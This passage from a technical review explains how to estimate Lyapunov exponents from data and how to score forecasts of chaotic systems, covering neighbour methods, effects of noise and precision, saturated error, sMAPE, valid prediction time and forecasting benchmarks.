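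4. Continue to the end of the record, add up the values of ln(L′/L) and divide by the total time.

A record never contains a replacement in exactly the right direction, so step 3 is a compromise between closeness and direction. If the time in step 2 is too long, the pair passes through a fold of the attractor, where separated trajectories come back together, and the estimate is too low.

Michael Rosenstein, James Collins and Carlo De Luca published a method in 1993 that needs no replacements:

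1. Find the nearest neighbour of every state in the record.
2. Measure the distance between the two members of each pair after one step, two steps, three steps and so on.
3. For each number of steps, average the logarithms of these distances over all pairs.
4. Plot the averages against time and fit a line to the straight part of the curve. Its slope is λ.

Holger Kantz's version, published in 1994, uses every neighbour within a chosen radius instead of the nearest one. For each state it takes the logarithm of the average distance to these neighbours, then averages the logarithms over all states. The analyst repeats the calculation for several radii and several values of m and accepts the slope only if it is the same every time.

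With the Rosenstein and Kantz methods, the analyst can see whether the growth is exponential, because only exponential growth gives a straight line. Wolf's algorithm returns a number whether or not the growth is exponential, and that number tends to be positive. Given random numbers, it would pick pairs that happen to be close and record rapid separation because the next values are unrelated. Almomani and Ajjarapu report that forecasting studies use Wolf's algorithm more than any other to confirm that a series is chaotic, but a positive exponent from it is weak evidence of chaos. A study of electricity prices in New England also ran the analysis on surrogate data, artificial series that share simple statistics with the original but follow no deterministic rule. If the surrogates give a similar exponent, a positive λ is not evidence of chaos.

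All three methods have to exclude neighbours that are close in time. Consecutive measurements are close together because the system has barely moved, and they stay close because they follow the same path, so including them pulls the estimate towards zero. Wolf and colleagues require a separation in time of at least one average orbit. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* uses an exclusion window of 1,000 time steps and a delay of 6 in a worked example with data from a carbon dioxide laser. The slope is 0.38 per step of the reduced record, or 0.007 per microsecond, which gives a Lyapunov time of about 140 microseconds.

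The last choice is which stretch of the curve to fit. The curve usually bends at the start, while the gaps between trajectories turn towards the direction of fastest growth, and flattens at the end, when the distances saturate. If there is no straight part in between, the data don't support an estimate, even though a line can still be fitted.

In 1985 Masaki Sano and Yasuji Sawada proposed a method that estimates all the exponents. For each state in the record, it finds nearby states, notes where each one is a step later, and fits by least squares the matrix that best turns the old displacements into the new ones. The rescaling method then gives the exponents, with these matrices in place of the linearised equations. The method returns one exponent per embedding dimension, so embedding the Lorenz system in five dimensions yields two that don't belong to the system. Strongly negative exponents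 are also hard to recover, because a record that stays on the attractor contains hardly any motion towards it. Wolf and colleagues regarded fitting local matrices as essentially equivalent to their own approach, with the same sensitivity to noise and to the amount of data.

### Noise and short records

The neighbour methods need pairs of points close enough that their separation can grow for several Lyapunov times before it saturates. The typical distance to the nearest of N independent points on an attractor of dimension D is roughly N^(−1/D) of the attractor's width. For the Lorenz attractor, with D about 2.06, a record of 1,000 points gives a distance of 3.5% and at most 3.4 Lyapunov times of growth, and 100,000 points give 0.4% and 5.6 Lyapunov times. With D = 6, even 100,000 points allow less than two Lyapunov times, which is hardly enough to fit a straight line.

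Noise limits the growth in a similar way. Measurement errors of 5% hide any real gap smaller than 5%, so growth is visible for at most three Lyapunov times, however long the record is. Noise also changes the shape of the curve. The pairs that look closest do so partly because their errors happened to cancel, so the distance jumps at the first step and then grows slowly until the real gap exceeds the noise. Fitting a line to the jump overestimates λ, and fitting one to the slow part underestimates it. Almomani and Ajjarapu rate Wolf's method as the least robust to noise of the three and Kantz's as the most robust.

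Their survey also includes an estimate that cannot be right. One study of a rooftop solar installation reported an exponent of 0.0000934 and cited it as evidence of chaos. The corresponding Lyapunov time is about 10,700 time steps. If each step is ten minutes, the period for which the study made its forecasts, that is 74 days. A forecaster who starts with a 1% error and tolerates 40% should then be able to predict the panels' output for about nine months, but no one can forecast clouds that far ahead.

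Almomani and Ajjarapu suspect that the estimator was responding to the daily cycle of sunlight, which would explain the result. The nearest neighbour of a sunny afternoon is another sunny afternoon, and the two stay similar hour after hour because the sun follows nearly the same path, so the average distance barely grows. A study of daily solar production in Morocco found an exponent of 0.2383, which gives a Lyapunov time of about four days if time is measured in days.

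The survey calls the horizon formula a model-independent upper bound on how far ahead any method can forecast, but this holds only if the series comes from a chaotic system with a fixed λ and the estimate is correct. In a study of Tunisia's daily peak electricity demand, the estimated exponent rose substantially after 2000, as air conditioning spread, so one λ for the whole period would describe neither the earlier system nor the later one. The survey gives λ ≈ 0.032 for 1996–2004 and a horizon of about three days when the tolerance is e times the initial error. At that tolerance the horizon equals one Lyapunov time, 1/λ, which is about 31 days if λ is measured per day. Unless λ is in some other unit, one of the two figures is wrong by about a factor of ten.

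### From a trained model

When a system's equations are unknown, a trained model can be used in their place. Pathak and Lu (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, trained a reservoir computer on measured data and then let it run freely. The free-running network was a dynamical system whose equations they knew exactly, so they could calculate its exponents by differentiating those equations.

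This avoids the search for neighbours, which becomes impractical in high dimensions. They report that the method passed its hardest test, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes irregular wave patterns and has more Lyapunov exponents the larger the region it covers. The method requires the free-running network to reproduce the long-term statistics of the original system. If the network settles into a repeating cycle, for example, its exponents describe only that cycle.

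Velichko, Belyaev and Boriskov (2025), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, estimate λ from a model's forecast errors. They train the model on the first part of a record and test it on the rest, training it separately for each horizon of one step, two steps and so on. They take the geometric mean of the absolute errors at each horizon, and the slope of its logarithm against the horizon is the estimate of λ. The model's small error at the first step serves as the initial gap between nearby trajectories.

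They tested this on four one-variable maps, including the logistic map, with 500 parameter settings per map and 10,000 values per setting. Where the true exponents were positive, estimates from a nearest-neighbour predictor, which forecasts by averaging what followed the most similar past stretches, explained 99.7% to 99.9% of their variation. A random forest did almost as well. Where the true exponent was negative, the estimates dropped to about zero, because forecast errors in a regular series don't grow.

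The fit worked best with four to seven horizons. With more, the errors reached the spread of the data and stopped growing, which flattened the line. With the nearest-neighbour predictor, accuracy on the logistic map stayed above 96% for records of more than 200 values, but the random forest needed 625 values to do as well. With 50 values, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%, depending on the predictor, and below 25 values the estimates were useless. Noise of about 3% of the signal's size reduced accuracy with the nearest-neighbour predictor to 90%, and 10% noise reduced it to roughly 10%.

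These figures are a best case because Velichko and colleagues chose the settings whose estimates best matched the known exponents, which can't be done when the exponents are unknown. One-variable maps are also the easiest case for a neighbour search. With a nearest-neighbour predictor, the method is closely related to Rosenstein's, because the forecast error is essentially the separation between similar stretches of the record.

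### When a longer record gives a worse estimate

More data normally improve the estimate by supplying closer neighbours, but Velichko and Pham (2026), in *When More Data Become Less Informative*, found a case in which extra data ruin it because of the computer's arithmetic. A single-precision number keeps about seven significant digits and can take only finitely many values, so a computed orbit must eventually return to an earlier value and repeat exactly from then on.

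Single-precision orbits of the logistic map begin to repeat early. Velichko and Pham started 10,000 of them from random values, and all were repeating by step 7,612. About two thirds ended in the same cycle of 4,344 steps, and 19% stuck at a single value.

They then applied the forecast-error method to longer and longer records, using a predictor that averages what followed the three most similar past stretches. Once the training data include three exact copies of a stretch, the forecast is perfect at every horizon, so the errors no longer grow and the estimated exponent is zero.

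| Record of the logistic map (true λ = 0.693) | Values in the record | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| One single-precision orbit | 15,000 | 0.685 |
| One single-precision orbit | 20,000 | 0.183 |
| One single-precision orbit | 30,000 | 0.0002 |
| One single-precision orbit | 100,000 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 single-precision orbits of 100 values | 100,000 | 0.692 |
| One double-precision orbit | 100,000 | 0.699 |

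The single-precision orbit in the table first repeated a value at step 6,088, but the estimate was still good at 15,000 values. This is because the method fails only when the training data contain enough copies of a point to fill the predictor's whole neighbourhood. If the orbit takes μ steps to enter a cycle of length P, the predictor uses K neighbours, and 70% of the record is for training, the method fails at about (μ + KP)/0.7 values. For this orbit, with μ = 1,744, P = 4,344 and K = 3, that is about 21,000.

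The same thing happened with the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables and an exponent of 0.418. The formula predicted failure at 199,776 values, and the estimate fell from 0.426 at 120,000 values to 0.003 at 200,000.

Converting the stored single-precision values to double precision did not help, because the orbit had already repeated. Nudging the state to the next representable number every 100 steps kept the estimate near the true value. Starting many short orbits also worked with fewer values, but with a million values in total the orbits began to coincide and the estimate dropped to 0.516.

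Velichko and Pham limit their claim to methods that forecast from similar past stretches of the data. They tested two such methods on two maps. The rescaling method, which uses no catalogue of past states, gave the correct exponent for the Hénon map throughout. The result matters most for cheap hardware, such as microcontrollers, and for simulated data stored in low precision. Measured data are less affected because noise makes exact repeats rare, although coarse rounding by the instrument could bring them back.

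### The circularity of asking the model

An exponent computed from a trained model measures how fast errors grow in the model, which may differ from how fast they grow in the system. Suppose a model of the Lorenz system smooths out small differences, so that two nearby starting states separate at half the true rate. Its exponent would be 0.45 instead of 0.906. For an initial error of 1% and a tolerance of 40%, the horizon formula would then give 8.1 time units, but even a perfect model's forecast would stay within the tolerance for only about 4.1. Running the model from many slightly different states would not expose the mistake, because all the runs would separate too slowly. Some AI weather models damp small errors in this way.

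Methods based on forecast errors are partly protected because they test the model on data it has not seen, but their estimates still depend on the predictor as well as the system. Velichko and Pham replaced their averaging predictor with one that fits a local straight-line rule and feeds its forecasts back in. For the double-precision logistic map, whose true exponent is 0.693, this gave an estimate of 1.09 with 200,000 values and 0.59 with a million. They used this predictor only to study how the method fails and didn't claim that it measures λ accurately.

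Estimating the Lyapunov exponent independently of the forecast model avoids judging the model by its own exponent. If the system's equations are known, the rescaling method can provide this estimate. Otherwise, neighbour methods can estimate the exponent from the measurements. If the model's exponent is much smaller than the independent estimate, the model is probably damping errors.

For the same reason, a judge comparing several models should never score each one with its own exponent. If two models of the Lorenz system both stay accurate for 5 time units, and their own exponents are 0.45 and 1.8, their scores would be 2.3 and 9.0 Lyapunov times. The model that overestimates how fast errors grow would appear four times as good.

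### What an error in λ does to scores

A forecast's score in Lyapunov times is the time it stayed within tolerance multiplied by λ, so if λ is 20% too high, every score is 20% too high. For example, a forecast of the Lorenz system that lasts 5 time units scores 4.5 with the correct exponent and 5.4 with an exponent of 1.087. Magri and colleagues obtained two values for the same system, 0.929 and 0.905, and the difference between them changes the score by only about 0.1.

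An error in λ shifts the predicted horizon in the opposite direction, because the horizon formula divides by λ. An exponent that is 20% too high shortens the horizon by 17%, from 4.1 time units to 3.4 in the example with a 1% initial error. A forecast that lasts 4.1 units would then seem to exceed the theoretical limit.

An error in a system's estimated Lyapunov exponent multiplies every model's score on that system by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking there, but it can change a ranking based on averages over several systems. Suppose model A scores 5.0 and 3.0 on two systems and model B scores 4.0 and 4.1. B leads with an average of 4.05 to A's 4.0. If the exponent of the first system is 20% too high, the scores on that system become 6.0 for A and 4.8 for B, and A leads with an average of 4.5 to B's 4.45.

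Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same λ. Papers can differ in the units and system parameters behind λ as well as in their estimates of it. Wolf and colleagues list 2.16 for the Lorenz system, but in base-2 logarithms and for σ = 16, r = 45.92 and b = 4. That is 1.50 in natural logarithms, and errors grow faster with those parameters than with the standard ones. Using 2.16 with the standard parameters would make every score 2.4 times too large. Authors can help readers avoid such mistakes by stating the exponent they used and also giving each horizon in the system's own time units.

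## What forecast error measures after the horizon has passed

If most of a run lies beyond the forecast's horizon, most of its average error comes from the period after the forecast has lost track of the truth. The error in that period depends largely on chance, but its average also depends on how much the forecast varies, and is lowest for a forecast that does not vary at all.

### Where error stops growing

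In forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), as Bednář, Raidl and Mikšovský describe in *Recalculation of error growth models' parameters for the ECMWF forecast system*, the average error grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, and levels off at about the average distance between two states chosen at random. This levelling off is saturation. The simplest growth law they compare is one that Lorenz proposed in 1969:

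dE/dt = λE(1 − E/E∞)

E is the average error and E∞ is the value at which it saturates. While E is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the error grows exponentially at the rate λ. When E reaches half of E∞, its relative growth rate has fallen to λ/2. Under this law the error takes 4.4 Lyapunov times to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value, so a forecast loses its usefulness gradually.

Some researchers use the saturation level as the tolerance. *Estimating initial conditions for dynamical systems with incomplete information* (2021) defines the predictability horizon as the average number of steps before the forecast and the truth are further apart than two random points on the attractor. A higher tolerance would not make sense, because a random state would meet it about as often as a forecast would.

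### What a saturated error consists of

Take one variable, and let σₓ be the standard deviation of the truth, σ_f that of the forecast, b the difference between their long-run means (the bias), and ρ the correlation between them. The mean squared error is then

MSE = σₓ² + σ_f² + b² − 2ρσₓσ_f

The forecast and the truth can each be written as a mean plus a fluctuation. If b is the forecast's mean minus the truth's, the error is b plus the forecast's fluctuation minus the truth's. Squaring and averaging gives b², the two variances, and a cross term that measures how closely the fluctuations move together. The other cross terms vanish because the fluctuations average to zero.

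Early in a good forecast, ρ is close to 1 and the last term cancels nearly everything else. Once the forecast has lost track, ρ is zero and what remains is

saturated MSE = σₓ² + σ_f² + b²

A perfect model has the right variance and no bias, so its mean squared error levels off at 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the system. A forecast that always gives the long-run mean has no variance and no bias, so its error is σ², half that of the perfect model, even though it contains no information about the state on any particular day.

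After the horizon, a second run of the system itself would forecast no better than the perfect model. In their paper *Position*, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) plot three runs of the Lorenz system that start from the same state and, like Khovanov's noisy copies, soon diverge. If one run were the truth and another the forecast, the late error would be 2σ², which is larger than the error of a constant forecast at the mean.

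The root-mean-square error of a forecast saturates at √2 times that of the climatological average, or 41% above it, as ECMWF (2015) explains in its guide for forecast users. ECMWF adds that a good weather model's forecasts must be worse than the climatological average at some lead time, but that forecasts for users never should be. It also warns that making a model more realistic can increase its error.

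If a forecast is unbiased and has the right variance σ², its mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is its correlation with the outcome. This exceeds the error of a climatological forecast once ρ falls below one half. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe et al., 2013) gives figures that fit this formula for six-day forecasts of the height at which air pressure is 500 hectopascals, roughly the middle of the atmosphere by mass. The height's fluctuations around climatology had a standard deviation of 94 metres, and the forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 53 metres. The formula gives a correlation of 0.84, and the measured one was 0.83. If the correlation fell to zero, the root-mean-square error would be 133 metres for the model and 94 for climatology.

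In *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) define a model's relative forecast horizon as the lead time at which it becomes worse than a benchmark such as the long-term mean. Under Lorenz's growth law, a perfect model's error passes that of the long-term mean about 1.8 Lyapunov times after it passes a tolerance of 0.4 standard deviations.

### Why training on long-range error flattens forecasts

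Many forecasting models learn by adjusting their parameters to reduce squared error on past data. Suppose that, given what the forecaster knows now, the future value could turn out in many ways with mean m and variance v. If the forecaster predicts f, the expected squared error is

v + (f − m)²

The forecaster cannot change v, so the best choice is f = m, the average of the possible futures. At short range the possible futures are close together, and their average resembles each of them. Past the horizon they cover the whole attractor, and their average is the climatological mean. In the Lorenz system that mean has X = 0, which describes a fluid that isn't circulating, although the fluid in the model is almost always turning one way or the other.

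A realistic forecast fluctuates about the mean with the same variance σ² as the system itself. If those fluctuations are multiplied by a factor a, the mean squared error becomes σ²(1 + a² − 2aρ), where ρ is the correlation between the forecast and the outcome. The error is smallest when a = ρ, so the forecast that minimizes it flattens gradually toward the mean as the correlation falls.

| Correlation with truth (ρ) | Error of the realistic forecast | Best amplitude | Error at the best amplitude |
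|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10σ² | 0.95 | 0.10σ² |
| 0.8 | 0.40σ² | 0.8 | 0.36σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ² | 0.5 | 0.75σ² |
| 0.2 | 1.60σ² | 0.2 | 0.96σ² |
| 0 | 2.00σ² | 0 | 1.00σ² |

Damping gains almost nothing for a model trained to predict one short step ahead (near the top of this table), but it halves the error of a model trained on error at long range (near the bottom). In a free-running forecast, such a model applies the same rule at every step and usually has no information about how long it has been running. Training can therefore flatten the late forecast only by damping the rule itself, which also blurs the early forecast.

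### A window of 50 Lyapunov times

Suppose a judge scores two models over 50 Lyapunov times. Both have the right mean and variance. Model A has a horizon of 8 Lyapunov times and model B one of 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the error as a step, zero before the horizon and saturated after it. Model A is saturated for 42 of the 50 Lyapunov times and model B for 45, so their mean squared errors are

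A: (42/50) × 2σ² = 1.68σ²

B: (45/50) × 2σ² = 1.80σ²

A constant forecast at the system's mean has a mean squared error of σ², the system's variance. Model A forecasts 60% further ahead than model B, but its error is only 7% lower, and both models have much larger errors than the constant forecast, which does not track the system at all.

A realistic model scores below the flat line only if its horizon is longer than half the window, which here is 25 Lyapunov times. By the horizon formula, even a perfect model would need an initial error of about 6 × 10⁻¹² standard deviations to reach that horizon with a tolerance of 0.4 standard deviations. A model that followed the truth for 8 Lyapunov times and then went flat would have the same forecasting skill as model A but half its error, 0.84σ².

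Real errors rise gradually rather than in a single step, but this hardly affects the comparison between the models. Under Lorenz's growth law with the same tolerance, the average error equals that of a step 1.9 Lyapunov times after the horizon. The scores become 1.60σ² and 1.72σ², still 0.12σ² apart.

### How many starting points it takes

A gap of 0.12σ² is small compared with the random scatter from one window to the next. The scatter depends on the system, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the states follow a bell curve and become independent every 1.5 Lyapunov times. The squared difference between two unrelated states then averages 2σ² and has a standard deviation of √2 × 2σ², or 2.83σ². The 42 saturated Lyapunov times of model A contain 28 independent values, so their average has a standard deviation of 2.83σ²/√28, or 0.53σ². The saturated period makes up 84% of the window,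 so it adds a scatter of 0.45σ² to the final score, nearly four times the gap between the models.

Comparing both models with the same truth helps a little, because an unusual stretch of truth affects both scores. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 0.56σ². The worse model scores better about 42% of the time on a single window, and about 25% of the time with 10 starting points. It takes roughly 90 starting points for the gap to reach twice its standard error, the usual minimum for calling a difference real. If states stay related for 3 Lyapunov times instead of 1.5, the required number of starting points doubles.

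About 95% of the variance in the difference between the two models' errors comes from the part of the window in which neither forecast still follows the true trajectory. That part adds nothing to the expected difference, since both models have the same saturated error. The expected difference arises entirely between 5 and 8 Lyapunov times.

Scoring only the first 10 Lyapunov times gives 0.4σ² for A and 1.0σ² for B. The gap is now 0.6σ² with a standard deviation of 0.85σ², so eight starting points are enough to tell the models apart. If each model's horizon also varies by about 2 Lyapunov times between starting points, it takes about a dozen. With a window of only 4 Lyapunov times, neither model has failed yet and the scores hardly differ. The valid prediction time, which is the time until the error passes a tolerance, can be measured without choosing a window.

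Some recent evaluations stay within this range. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) compares learned models of three-variable chaotic systems and reports errors at one and five Lyapunov times for 500 test trajectories. Under the assumptions above, even if a model's error were saturated for all five Lyapunov times, the scatter of its average squared error over 500 starts would be only about 0.07σ².

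### Absolute error, sMAPE and correlation

For normally distributed values, a perfect model has a mean absolute error of 1.13σ once its forecasts are unrelated to the actual state. The flat line's is 0.80σ, so the ratio is again √2. Wesselkamp and colleagues measure skill as one minus the ratio of the model's absolute error to the benchmark's, so a perfect model ends with a skill of −0.41 and the flat line stays at zero.

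The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, is less predictable. It divides each error by the average size of forecast and truth and expresses the result as a percentage, so it runs from 0 to 200:

sMAPE = average of 200 × |f − x|/(|f| + |x|)

Adding a constant to the data changes sMAPE because the sizes of f and x depend on where zero is. Suppose a town's temperature has a mean of 0 °C and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. In Celsius, a flat line at the mean always predicts zero and scores 200, the worst possible, while a perfect model that has lost track of the actual weather scores about 144. In kelvin, the same flat line scores better than the model, 2.9 against 4.1.

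Correlation doesn't depend on units, and multiplying a forecast's fluctuations by a positive constant leaves it unchanged. For this reason, Thorpe and colleagues advise looking at correlation alongside root-mean-square error, which a model that varies too little can lower without forecasting any better. The correlation of a constant forecast is undefined, because the formula divides by the forecast's standard deviation, which is zero.

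Selective smoothing can still raise a forecast's correlation. Suppose a forecast gets half of the variance exactly right and the other half is unrelated to the truth. If the forecaster deletes the unrelated half, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.71, although the forecast has gained no information. Long windows are also a problem for correlation. Over 50 Lyapunov times, models A and B would have correlations of about 0.16 and 0.10, a difference smaller than the scatter of about 0.16 on each.

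*Forecast verification using information and noise*, an ECMWF report, makes the related criticism that root-mean-square error and correlation both mix the effects of bias with those of forecast uncertainty.

### Where the argument weakens

Some forecasts stay correlated with the truth after the horizon has passed. If the seasons account for 70% of the variance of a town's temperature, a perfect model still predicts that part correctly years ahead, and its late error is 2 × 0.3σ², or 0.6σ². It therefore beats the flat line, whose error is σ², at any range. The fair benchmark is then the average for the date, which has an error of 0.3σ², so the model's late error is again twice the benchmark's. For the same reason, forecasters at ECMWF subtract the climatological value for the date from both forecast and truth before correlating them.

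Different parts of a system can also lose predictability at different times. ECMWF's *Forecast User Guide* puts the limit at around day 2 for fronts and small low-pressure systems, day 4 for larger cyclones and day 8 for the long waves that circle the planet. On day 5 the error is saturated for some features and still growing for others, so no single horizon applies to the whole forecast. In systems with slow components, the limits are even further apart.

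Forecast data may also end before the error saturates. Bednář and colleagues studied ECMWF forecasts that stop at ten days, before the error levels off, so they had to estimate the saturation value. They concluded that the sum of the forecast and truth variances gives the wrong value for these forecasts.

If a model leaves the attractor, its error may not saturate. Durstewitz and colleagues ran forecasting models for 10,000 steps. The standard models they had trained themselves either diverged or settled on a flat line, and most of the large pretrained ones ended at a constant or in a repeating cycle. Models trained to reproduce a system's dynamics kept its long-run behaviour much better. By the variance formula, late squared error would rank the diverging models last, which is reasonable, but it would also rank the flat ones ahead of the models with realistic dynamics.

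Mean squared error still depends on a model's variance and bias after it saturates, so Durstewitz and colleagues go too far in saying that it and percentage errors "become meaningless after some finite time". A model whose fluctuations are 20% too large saturates at 2.44σ² instead of 2σ², and a bias of 0.3σ adds 0.09σ². An unbiased model with a late error of 1.5σ² has only half the variance it should. A realistic model should therefore have a late error of 2σ², and a lower error means its variance is too small. But faults can cancel, and a model with 80% of the right variance and a bias of 0.45σ also has an error of about 2σ². Comparing the mean and variance directly reveals both faults, and is one of the simplest ways to judge a model beyond its horizon.

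A flat forecast suits users whose losses grow with the square of the error, because the average of the possible futures is then the best single number to act on, even if the system rarely visits that state. ECMWF accordingly treats low variability as bad in a weather model but good in a forecast prepared for the public. A flat forecast can be the right one to issue, but it is poor evidence that the model has learned how the system moves.

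Late error is mostly noise when the models being ranked all have the right mean and variance. If they differ in variance, late error is systematically lower for the model whose forecasts vary less, and testing from more starting points only makes that ranking more certain.

### A measured case

Schötz, White and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems*, although it was not their main purpose. They ran 51 forecasting methods and variants on three versions of the Lorenz system, one with the standard parameters, one with parameters drawn at random, and one with parameters that vary with the state. Each forecast started from the exact state and ran for 10 time units, about nine Lyapunov times of the standard system. They repeated every test 100 times with new starting states. One of the methods always predicted the mean of the training data.

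The flat line came last in every setting by valid prediction time, but its sMAPE rank depended on the difficulty of the task. Its sMAPE ranks on the three systems were 50th, 49th and 42nd with exact data at regular intervals, where the best methods stayed accurate for most of the window. They were 15th, 9th and 3rd with noisy data at irregular intervals, where no method had an average valid prediction time above 2.3 time units.

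The last of these results, on the system whose parameters vary with the state, shows how far the two scores can disagree.

| Method | Valid time (of 10 time units) | Rank by valid time | sMAPE | Rank by sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian processes fitted to the trajectory and then to the equations | 1.5 | 1 | 59 | 27 |
| Copying what followed the most similar past state | 1.4 | 2 | 46 | 1 |
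| Polynomial rule for the next change of state | 0.0 | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Flat line at the mean | 0.0 | 51 | 53 | 3 |

The method that stayed accurate longest ranks 27th by sMAPE, behind two methods whose valid time rounds to zero. Schötz and colleagues attribute such disagreements between the two measures to forecasts that start well and diverge later instead of defaulting to a constant.

They also checked how many repetitions a ranking needs, using their own score, which ignores any recovery after a forecast fails. With 100 repetitions the order was mostly stable, apart from swaps between neighbouring ranks. With 10, most methods were indistinguishable. So when methods are close together, even a score that concentrates on the early part of the forecast needs more than a handful of starting points.

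In most settings the scores produced similar rankings. The large disagreements came from difficult tasks, where every forecast failed early and errors over the rest of the window determined the sMAPE. Schötz and colleagues also tested methods on a database of 133 chaotic systems, where the flat line came last by their own score. The sMAPE ranks given here come from variants of a single system and windows of about nine Lyapunov times, so they don't show how large the effect would be over 50 Lyapunov times.

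## Scoring forecasts in Lyapunov times

Most benchmarks of chaotic forecasting avoid the problem of late error by measuring how long a forecast lasts. To find a forecast's valid prediction time, the judge starts a free-running forecast f from a state on the attractor, compares it with the reference trajectory x, and computes the normalised error at each moment:

E(t) = √[(1/d) Σᵢ (fᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t))²/σᵢ²]

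Here d is the number of variables and σᵢ is the long-run standard deviation of variable i. The score, in Lyapunov times, is

valid prediction time = λ × (first time t at which E(t) > ε)

By the horizon formula, this score is about ln(ε/δ), where δ is now the effective initial error, which is the error in the starting state plus the model's one-step errors converted into an equivalent starting error. The exponent λ cancels out, so forecasters with the same δ get about the same score on fast and slow systems. If one model leads another by 3 Lyapunov times on the same test, its effective initial error is about 20 times smaller.

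### Tolerance, normaliser and crossing rule

Durstewitz and colleagues give 0.3 to 0.5 as the common range for ε and call the choice arbitrary. Raising ε from 0.3 to 0.5 adds ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.5 Lyapunov times, to any forecast's score, which increases a score of 10 by about 5% and a score of 1 by about 50%.

The choice of normaliser has a similar effect. Some researchers divide the error by the typical size of the state instead of its standard deviation. In the Lorenz system, Z averages about 23.5, so the state's typical size is nearly twice its standard deviation (28 against 15, with the three variables combined). The same tolerance then allows an error 1.9 times as large, which adds 0.6 Lyapunov times to the score. A standard deviation computed from a short stretch of data can make the tolerance too strict. If the system circles one wing throughout that stretch, X varies less than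 usual and the standard deviation is too small.

Other benchmarks use sMAPE instead of the normalised error, with tolerances of 30 to 50 on its scale of 0 to 200. For a variable that follows a bell curve around zero, an average sMAPE of 50 corresponds to a normalised error of about 0.26, and 30 corresponds to about 0.12. These tolerances are stricter than normalised-error tolerances of 0.5 and 0.3, but only for variables centred on zero, since sMAPE depends on where zero is.

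The definition also needs a rule for forecasts that fail and then recover. Durstewitz and colleagues write the valid prediction time as the last time at which the error is below ε, not the time just before it first rises above ε. The two are the same if the error only increases, but it can also fall, because two unrelated trajectories on the same attractor sometimes pass close to each other. In a system with two normally distributed variables, unrelated states are within a tolerance of 0.4 about 8% of the time. In a long window, the last such close pass usually falls near the end, however poor the forecast, so applying the formula literally would mostly measure the length of the window.

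The first-crossing rule can count a forecast as finished too early. A forecast that switches wings slightly before the true system does can have a large error for a moment and then match the truth again.

### Running averages

Some benchmarks apply the tolerance to the average error since the start of the forecast. Suppose the error is zero until time T and jumps to a constant level S afterwards. At a later time t the average is S(t − T)/t, which reaches the tolerance at

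t = T/(1 − ε/S)

If S is 100 and the tolerance is 50, the average crosses the tolerance at 2T, so a forecast that fails after 7 Lyapunov times scores 14. If the error rises gradually instead of jumping, the result changes by only a few tenths of a Lyapunov time.

Changing the tolerance or the normaliser shifts the score by a fixed amount, whereas a running average multiplies it by a factor that depends on S.

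| Late sMAPE (S) | Running average reaches 50 at |
|---|---|
| 144 | 1.5T |
| 100 | 2T |
| 75 | 3T |
| 50 or less | never |

The first row applies to a perfect model of a variable that follows a bell curve around zero. The last row can also occur in practice. The Lorenz variable Z stays well above zero, and two unrelated trajectories of it have an average sMAPE of about 44, so a realistic forecast judged only on Z would never fail. When a benchmark averages scores over many systems, forecasts of systems with variables far from zero benefit most from this effect.

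Averages of squared error give much shorter horizons. The error of a realistic forecast saturates at √2 standard deviations, so the running root-mean-square error reaches 0.5 at 1.14T.

### Differences between starting points

Because horizons vary with the starting state, a model has a distribution of scores. A simple approximation treats the logarithm of the error as a random walk with a steady upward drift. The mean horizon is then still ln(ε/δ) Lyapunov times, and the variance of the horizon is proportional to the mean. If forecasts with a mean horizon of 4 have a standard deviation of 2, a model accurate enough to reach a mean of 16 will have a standard deviation of 4. Some starting states give unusually long horizons, which pull the mean above the median. In the first case the median is about 3.6, so a model scored by its mean will seem about 10% better than an identical one scored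 by its median.

If forecast horizons have a standard deviation of 2 Lyapunov times across starting points, their mean over 20 starting points has a standard error of 0.45 Lyapunov times, compared with 2 for a single starting point. A forecast that is still accurate when the test ends has an unknown horizon, and counting it as the length of the test lowers the mean. This does not affect the median if more than half of the forecasts fail within the test.

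The cumulative maximum error, which Schötz and colleagues proposed in the study described in the previous section, removes the need to choose a tolerance. At each moment it takes the largest normalised error so far, so a forecast gets no credit for drifting back towards the truth. Suppose we cap this value at 1 and average it over a window of length W. The result, C, has a simple relation to the valid prediction time. At any moment, the gap between 1 and the capped maximum is the share of tolerances between 0 and 1 that the forecast has not yet exceeded. Adding up this gap over the window gives

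W(1 − C) = average of the first-crossing times for all tolerances from 0 to 1

While errors grow exponentially, that average equals the first-crossing time for a tolerance of 1/e, or about 0.37. Allowing for saturation raises the equivalent tolerance to 0.42. The cumulative maximum error therefore measures nearly the same horizon as a tolerance in the middle of the usual range, but without a sharp cut-off that a brief spike could trigger. It still depends on the window length, because a window much longer than the horizon pushes every score towards 1.

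### A benchmark of 24 methods on 135 systems

The most cited long horizons come from *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2024), which tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems, using 17 error measures. The systems, which include those of Lorenz, Rössler and Chua, are sets of equations with a few variables each. Gilpin solved the equations without adding noise and sampled each solution at 100 points per period of its dominant oscillation.

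Gilpin trained each method on ten periods (1,000 points), which covered 11 Lyapunov times on average. He tuned one setting per method, the number of past values the model uses at once or its equivalent, by checking forecasts of the next two periods. He then refitted the tuned method to the first ten periods of a single new trajectory of the same system and scored its free-running forecast of up to 50 further periods.

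The best methods were large general-purpose neural networks with no built-in knowledge of dynamical systems. They included N-BEATS (a stack of plain fully connected layers), its relative N-HiTS, a transformer and an LSTM (a recurrent network). Reservoir computers performed almost as well with about a hundredth of the training time. Methods with built-in dynamics, such as the neural differential equation, improved quickly with the first additional training data, but the large networks overtook them with more data. Some simple baselines did especially badly because they extended a slight linear trend until the forecast left the attractor.

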